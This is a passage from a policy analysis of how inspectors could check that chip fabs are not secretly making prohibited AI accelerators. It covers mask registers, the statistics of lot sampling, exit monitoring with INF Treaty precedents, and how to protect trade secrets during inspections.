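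*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on data centres, but it lists one unsolved research problem that matters for fabs, which is how to check that a scan of a chip's physical layout matches the code in which engineers described the design. Anyone enforcing a rule on authorised designs would face some version of this problem. A much cruder comparison would be enough to tell a phone processor from a conventional accelerator.

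None of these proposals relies on a layout check alone to reveal a reassigned line. Several also call for interviews or whistleblower protection, which need little new technology. Insiders revealed that Huawei had given its AI chips priority over phone chips, so they are a realistic source of information. Their reports are unpredictable, though, because fab staff may be loyal to the operator or may see only a false product name.

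### Which method could detect which violation

The table rates how well six methods would detect five violations. A "mask register" is a list of every mask a fab may use, which inspectors would verify. Nobody seems to have tested these methods against a fab operator who was trying to cheat, so the ratings are judgements.

| Violation | Layout baseline | Mask register | Lot records | Wafer sampling | Packaging and HBM accounts | Exit monitoring |
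|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden room | Strong | Weak | Weak | None until inspectors find the room | Partial | Partial |
| Extra tools | Strong | None | Partial | None | Weak | Partial, if it covers deliveries |
| Conversion to a newer node | Strong, if it lists tools | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Reassignment on the same node | None | Strong, if complete | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong, if inspectors open the boxes |
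| Under-reported output | Weak | None | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong |

A layout baseline is most useful for detecting changes that need space or machines. It does not directly help detect reassignment on the same process node, but inspectors can use it to identify which rooms, stores and exits the other methods have to cover.

#### Mask registers and lot records

The register could give each mask's serial number, product and layer, with an image of its pattern. Inspectors would compare the register with the masks in the fab's store and with deliveries from the mask shop. An unlisted mask would itself be a breach, like an undeclared pipe in a cascade hall, even if the fab had not yet printed a wafer with it.

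An operator could hide a full set of masks during a visit more easily than a pipe, because the set fits on a trolley. The lithography machines are a better place to check, because every wafer has to pass through them many times. A sealed reader on each machine could record every mask that staff load. The example fab in the capacity calculation has ten lithography machines, compared with 80 etching tools, so ten readers would cover it. The operator could copy a permitted label onto a prohibited mask, so inspectors would also have to compare the patterns on some masks with their own images.

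The register also needs to describe what is on the mask. It would probably have listed the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo under an ordinary customer's name. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* warns that Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary design firms to get around restrictions. An entry with the die size and the share of repeated compute blocks would be harder to disguise than one with only a company name.

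Lot records are weak evidence on their own because the operator writes them. They become more useful when inspectors can compare them with the mask readings. If the records list 1,000 lots of a phone chip but the readers show that 20 of those lots went through a different set of masks, inspectors can ask the operator to explain the mismatch.

#### Packaging and memory accounts

At a packaging plant, inspectors could use a material balance like the IAEA's for uranium, but measured in memory stacks instead of kilograms. They can count stacks exactly, so any discrepancy in the balance needs an explanation.

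The obvious excuse for missing memory stacks is that they were defective. Suppose a plant uses 500,000 stacks a month and reports 2 per cent as defective. If those 10,000 stacks actually worked, they would be enough for 2,000 accelerators with five stacks each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses the same problem for finished AI chips by treating a broken chip as a working one until officials have supervised and certified its destruction. A similar rule for memory stacks would close much of this loophole.

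These accounts are only a partial check on reassignment because they would miss accelerators without HBM and chips that a secret plant packaged with stockpiled memory.

### How many lots inspectors would have to sample

Suppose that a share $f$ of the lots in a fab is prohibited, and that inspectors draw $n$ lots at random. Each draw has a chance of $1-f$ of picking a permitted lot, so the chance of finding at least one prohibited lot is

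$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Solving for the number of lots gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - f)}$$

If 2 per cent of the lots are prohibited, inspectors need 149 lots for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

| Share of lots prohibited | Lots for a 50% chance | Lots for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 2% | 35 | 149 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

For a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation, inspectors need close to 3 divided by $f$ samples, where $f$ is the fraction of lots in violation, so a violation one-tenth the size requires ten times as many samples. The formula assumes that each draw is independent. If inspectors never examine the same lot twice, they need slightly fewer samples.

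Baker uses essentially the same formula for finished chips, where $f$ is the number of chips that would constitute a serious violation divided by the number in existence. If there are 2.5 billion chips in the world, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 a year for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation of 100,000 chips, or 580,000 a year for a violation of 10,000. Sampling at the fab is much more efficient, because a box of 25 wafers can carry about 1,500 accelerator dies and inspecting one wafer may be enough to identify them all.

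#### A worked example with monthly visits

In the earlier example, a fab starts 500 prohibited wafers (20 boxes) a month and has nearly 5,900 boxes in process. Suppose that inspectors visit once a month, draw 150 boxes and examine one wafer from each, and that they can recognise an accelerator only after its wafer has spent a month in the fab.

On the first visit, they can find nothing. On the next three, the fab contains 20, 40 and 60 recognisable boxes. The chance that inspectors miss them on all three visits is

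$$\left(1 - \frac{20}{5875}\right)^{150} \left(1 - \frac{40}{5875}\right)^{150} \left(1 - \frac{60}{5875}\right)^{150} \approx 0.046$$

They therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering the violation before the fab finishes its first prohibited lot.

The work looks manageable. If each wafer took five minutes, 150 wafers would take 12.5 hours on one inspection tool. Counting the dies on each wafer would be enough to clear most of them. If 5 per cent of the fab's wafers carried large permitted chips, inspectors would need to examine the compute blocks on only about ten wafers per visit.

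#### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every lot is open to selection. If the operator hid half of the prohibited lots, the 149 samples would give a 78 per cent chance of detection instead of 95, and if it hid all of them, the chance would be zero. Inspectors should therefore select lots by their position in the stockers and at the tools rather than from the operator's list. They would also have to watch the doors while they worked. Baker recommends this at data centres, where staff could move chips out of rooms that inspectors had not yet reached.

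The calculation also assumes that inspectors classify every sampled lot correctly. If they failed to recognise one prohibited lot in five, 149 samples would give a 91 per cent chance of detection, and they would need 186 to reach 95 per cent. If they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of permitted lots, each round of 149 would produce one or two false alarms on average, so they would need to examine flagged lots a second time, more carefully, before accusing anyone.

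An operator can also cause errors deliberately. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One of them allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during a data-centre inspection. The paper recommends checking the credentials of company representatives, testing that the equipment works and looking for signs of tampering on serial-number labels. Fab inspectors would similarly have to check the identification marks on the wafers themselves, because staff can easily change the label on a box.

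Examining one wafer per box is straightforward when all the wafers in the box are the same, but an operator could mix a few prohibited wafers into many boxes. Inspectors can deal with this by choosing both the box and the slot at random. Then $f$ becomes the share of wafers, and the formula still holds.

### Monitoring the exits

Inspectors could stay out of most of the fab if they checked the wafers leaving it. The United States and the Soviet Union used exit monitoring under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned most missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. For thirteen years, each side could inspect designated sites that had previously made such missiles. Scher and colleagues explain that inspectors could not enter the site, but could watch the perimeter continuously and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, any departing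 vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile.

The treaty's inspectors faced a version of line reassignment. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and went on making a permitted one, the SS-25. Inspectors at the gate had to make sure that the missiles leaving the factory were SS-25s.

Exit monitoring has two disadvantages at a fab. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors can tell little about what a chip does from its outward appearance. Wafers are also easier to smuggle out than missiles. A missile needs a large vehicle, but 500 bare wafers weigh only about 64 kilograms, and staff could carry them out a few at a time. Inspectors would have to control side doors, waste and hand luggage as well as lorries.

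A fab ships few enough boxes that inspectors could examine one wafer from each. The example fab ships about 1,470 boxes a month, or 49 a day, so at five minutes per box the inspections would take about four hours a day. If the operator hid one prohibited wafer in each of 500 boxes, the chance that inspectors choosing at random would pick a permitted wafer every time is $(24/25)^{500}$, or less than one in 700 million.

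Finished wafers are also easier to identify, because all the layers are in place and the contacts for the memory are visible. Opening the boxes would require a clean enclosure at the exit, but the wafers have to leave their boxes for electrical testing anyway.

The main drawback of inspecting at the exit is delay. Inspectors would see nothing until the first prohibited wafers were finished, after about four months, though the chips would still need packaging then. An operator could also keep finished wafers inside the fab. At 500 wafers a month, a year's production would be 6,000 wafers in 240 boxes, which the state could remove all at once after expelling the inspectors.

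Inspectors could limit this risk by comparing the number of blank wafers that arrive with the number of wafers that leave. But the missing 500 wafers are only 1.4 per cent of the monthly total, which the operator might attribute to breakage. Inspectors would therefore need to enter the building occasionally to count what was in storage.

The treaty also could not show what happened elsewhere. After the inspections ended, Russia developed a missile that violated the INF Treaty. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia about five years after development began.

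A chip treaty with many members might rely more on instruments and less on inspectors at fab exits. Uppsala University (2026) found that in past treaties, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. An automatic camera in a sealed enclosure could photograph each sampled wafer, and inspectors could visit only when it flagged one.

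### Protecting the fab's secrets

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a "transparency-security tradeoff" among the main challenges in its table of contents. At a fab, this tradeoff is more severe for some records than for others.

| Information | What a rival could learn | What inspectors need | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and tool list | Capacity, suppliers and room for expansion | Position and serial number of each tool | Files stay at the fab under joint seal |
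| Process flow | The order and number of steps | Passes through each tool group | Totals instead of the full sequence |
| Recipes | The settings behind good yields | Nothing, for most checks | Covered or switched-off screens |
| Masks | A customer's circuit, and how the fab adjusts patterns so that they print correctly | Die size and repeated blocks | Coarse images, analysed on site |
| Lot records | Customers' orders and the fab's yields | Wafer counts for each product family | Code numbers instead of customers' names |

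Recipes are probably a fab's most valuable secret, since they take years of trial and error to develop. But inspectors have little use for them, because the same recipes can make both permitted and prohibited chips. Reading them would rarely show which kind a fab was making.

Several measures that protect confidential information in cascade halls would transfer easily to fabs. Inspectors could follow an escorted route past the stockers and tools, with displays and experimental machines covered, and leave the layout record at the fab under joint seal.

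Secrets on the wafer itself are harder to protect. In a cascade hall, inspectors can examine the pipes they need to see without seeing the secret parts of the centrifuges, which are inside the casings. On a wafer, they have to examine the pattern that the customer wants to keep secret.

One solution is to limit the camera's resolution. Suppose 144 compute units occupy half of an 800-square-millimetre die, so each is about 1.7 millimetres wide. A camera whose pixels each cover 20 micrometres would show each unit as more than 80 pixels across, enough to reveal the regular array. Those pixels would be hundreds of times wider than a transistor, so the image would not show how the circuits work. It would still reveal the general layout of a chip that the customer might not have announced yet, but competitors can photograph the chip once it is on sale, so the layout is usually secret only for a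 limited time.

A yes-or-no result would reveal even less. Software on the inspection device could measure the die's size and the share of it taken up by repeated blocks, compare both with the treaty's limits, and report only whether the wafer needs a closer look. Chemical weapons inspectors work under a similar restriction when they test only for listed compounds. Both sides would probably need to examine the device's design and then jointly seal it, so that the operator could trust that it kept no other data and inspectors could trust that the operator had not altered it.

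### Whether fab owners would accept inspectors

Fab owners could argue that these protections are not enough. A contract chipmaker's business depends on customers' confidence that their designs are safe, and a leak cannot be undone. Inspections could interrupt production or contaminate wafers. Inspectors would also learn which parts of the fab limit its output, which is useful to a competitor even without any process recipes.

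Governments would have a stronger objection. The United States restricts which tools and technical information can go to Chinese fabs, yet Scher and colleagues want the United States and China each to verify the agreement for themselves. If that meant Chinese inspectors in the most advanced fabs, American officials would fear that the inspectors could learn what export controls are meant to keep from China. China might likewise fear that American intelligence officers would pose as inspectors.

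Centrifuge owners raised much the same objections before 1983 and still accepted limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), partly because their competitors had to accept it too. Equal treatment could also reassure chipmakers. It answers the governments' objection less fully, because the country with the more advanced fabs has more to lose from equal access. Both sides might more readily accept inspectors from third countries who would share only yes-or-no results.

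Taiwan poses a legal problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of the United Nations. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan also has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The number of inspections should not be a serious obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. Monthly visits to 20 fabs would mean 240 inspections a year, while the IAEA carries out about 2,900, according to Baker. Older fabs that can also make useful accelerators would add to the 240.

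The best reply to an owner who refuses to let inspectors open boxes at the exit is that the fab could be closed instead. The draft treaty provides for closing AI chip production that inspectors cannot monitor. Barnett and colleagues also describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which rival states could check more easily than the output of a working fab. They give verified shutdowns a "high" readiness rating, since satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab is running. An owner facing closure would probably let inspectors open the boxes.

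That reply works only after governments have agreed to limit AI chips and are prepared to enforce the limit. Until then, the alternative to inspections is no inspections, so fab owners have little reason to volunteer for more than a trial. In a trial, a chipmaker could mix a few wafers of large AI dies into an ordinary production run and ask outside inspectors to find them. This would give the first real figures for the check's error rate.
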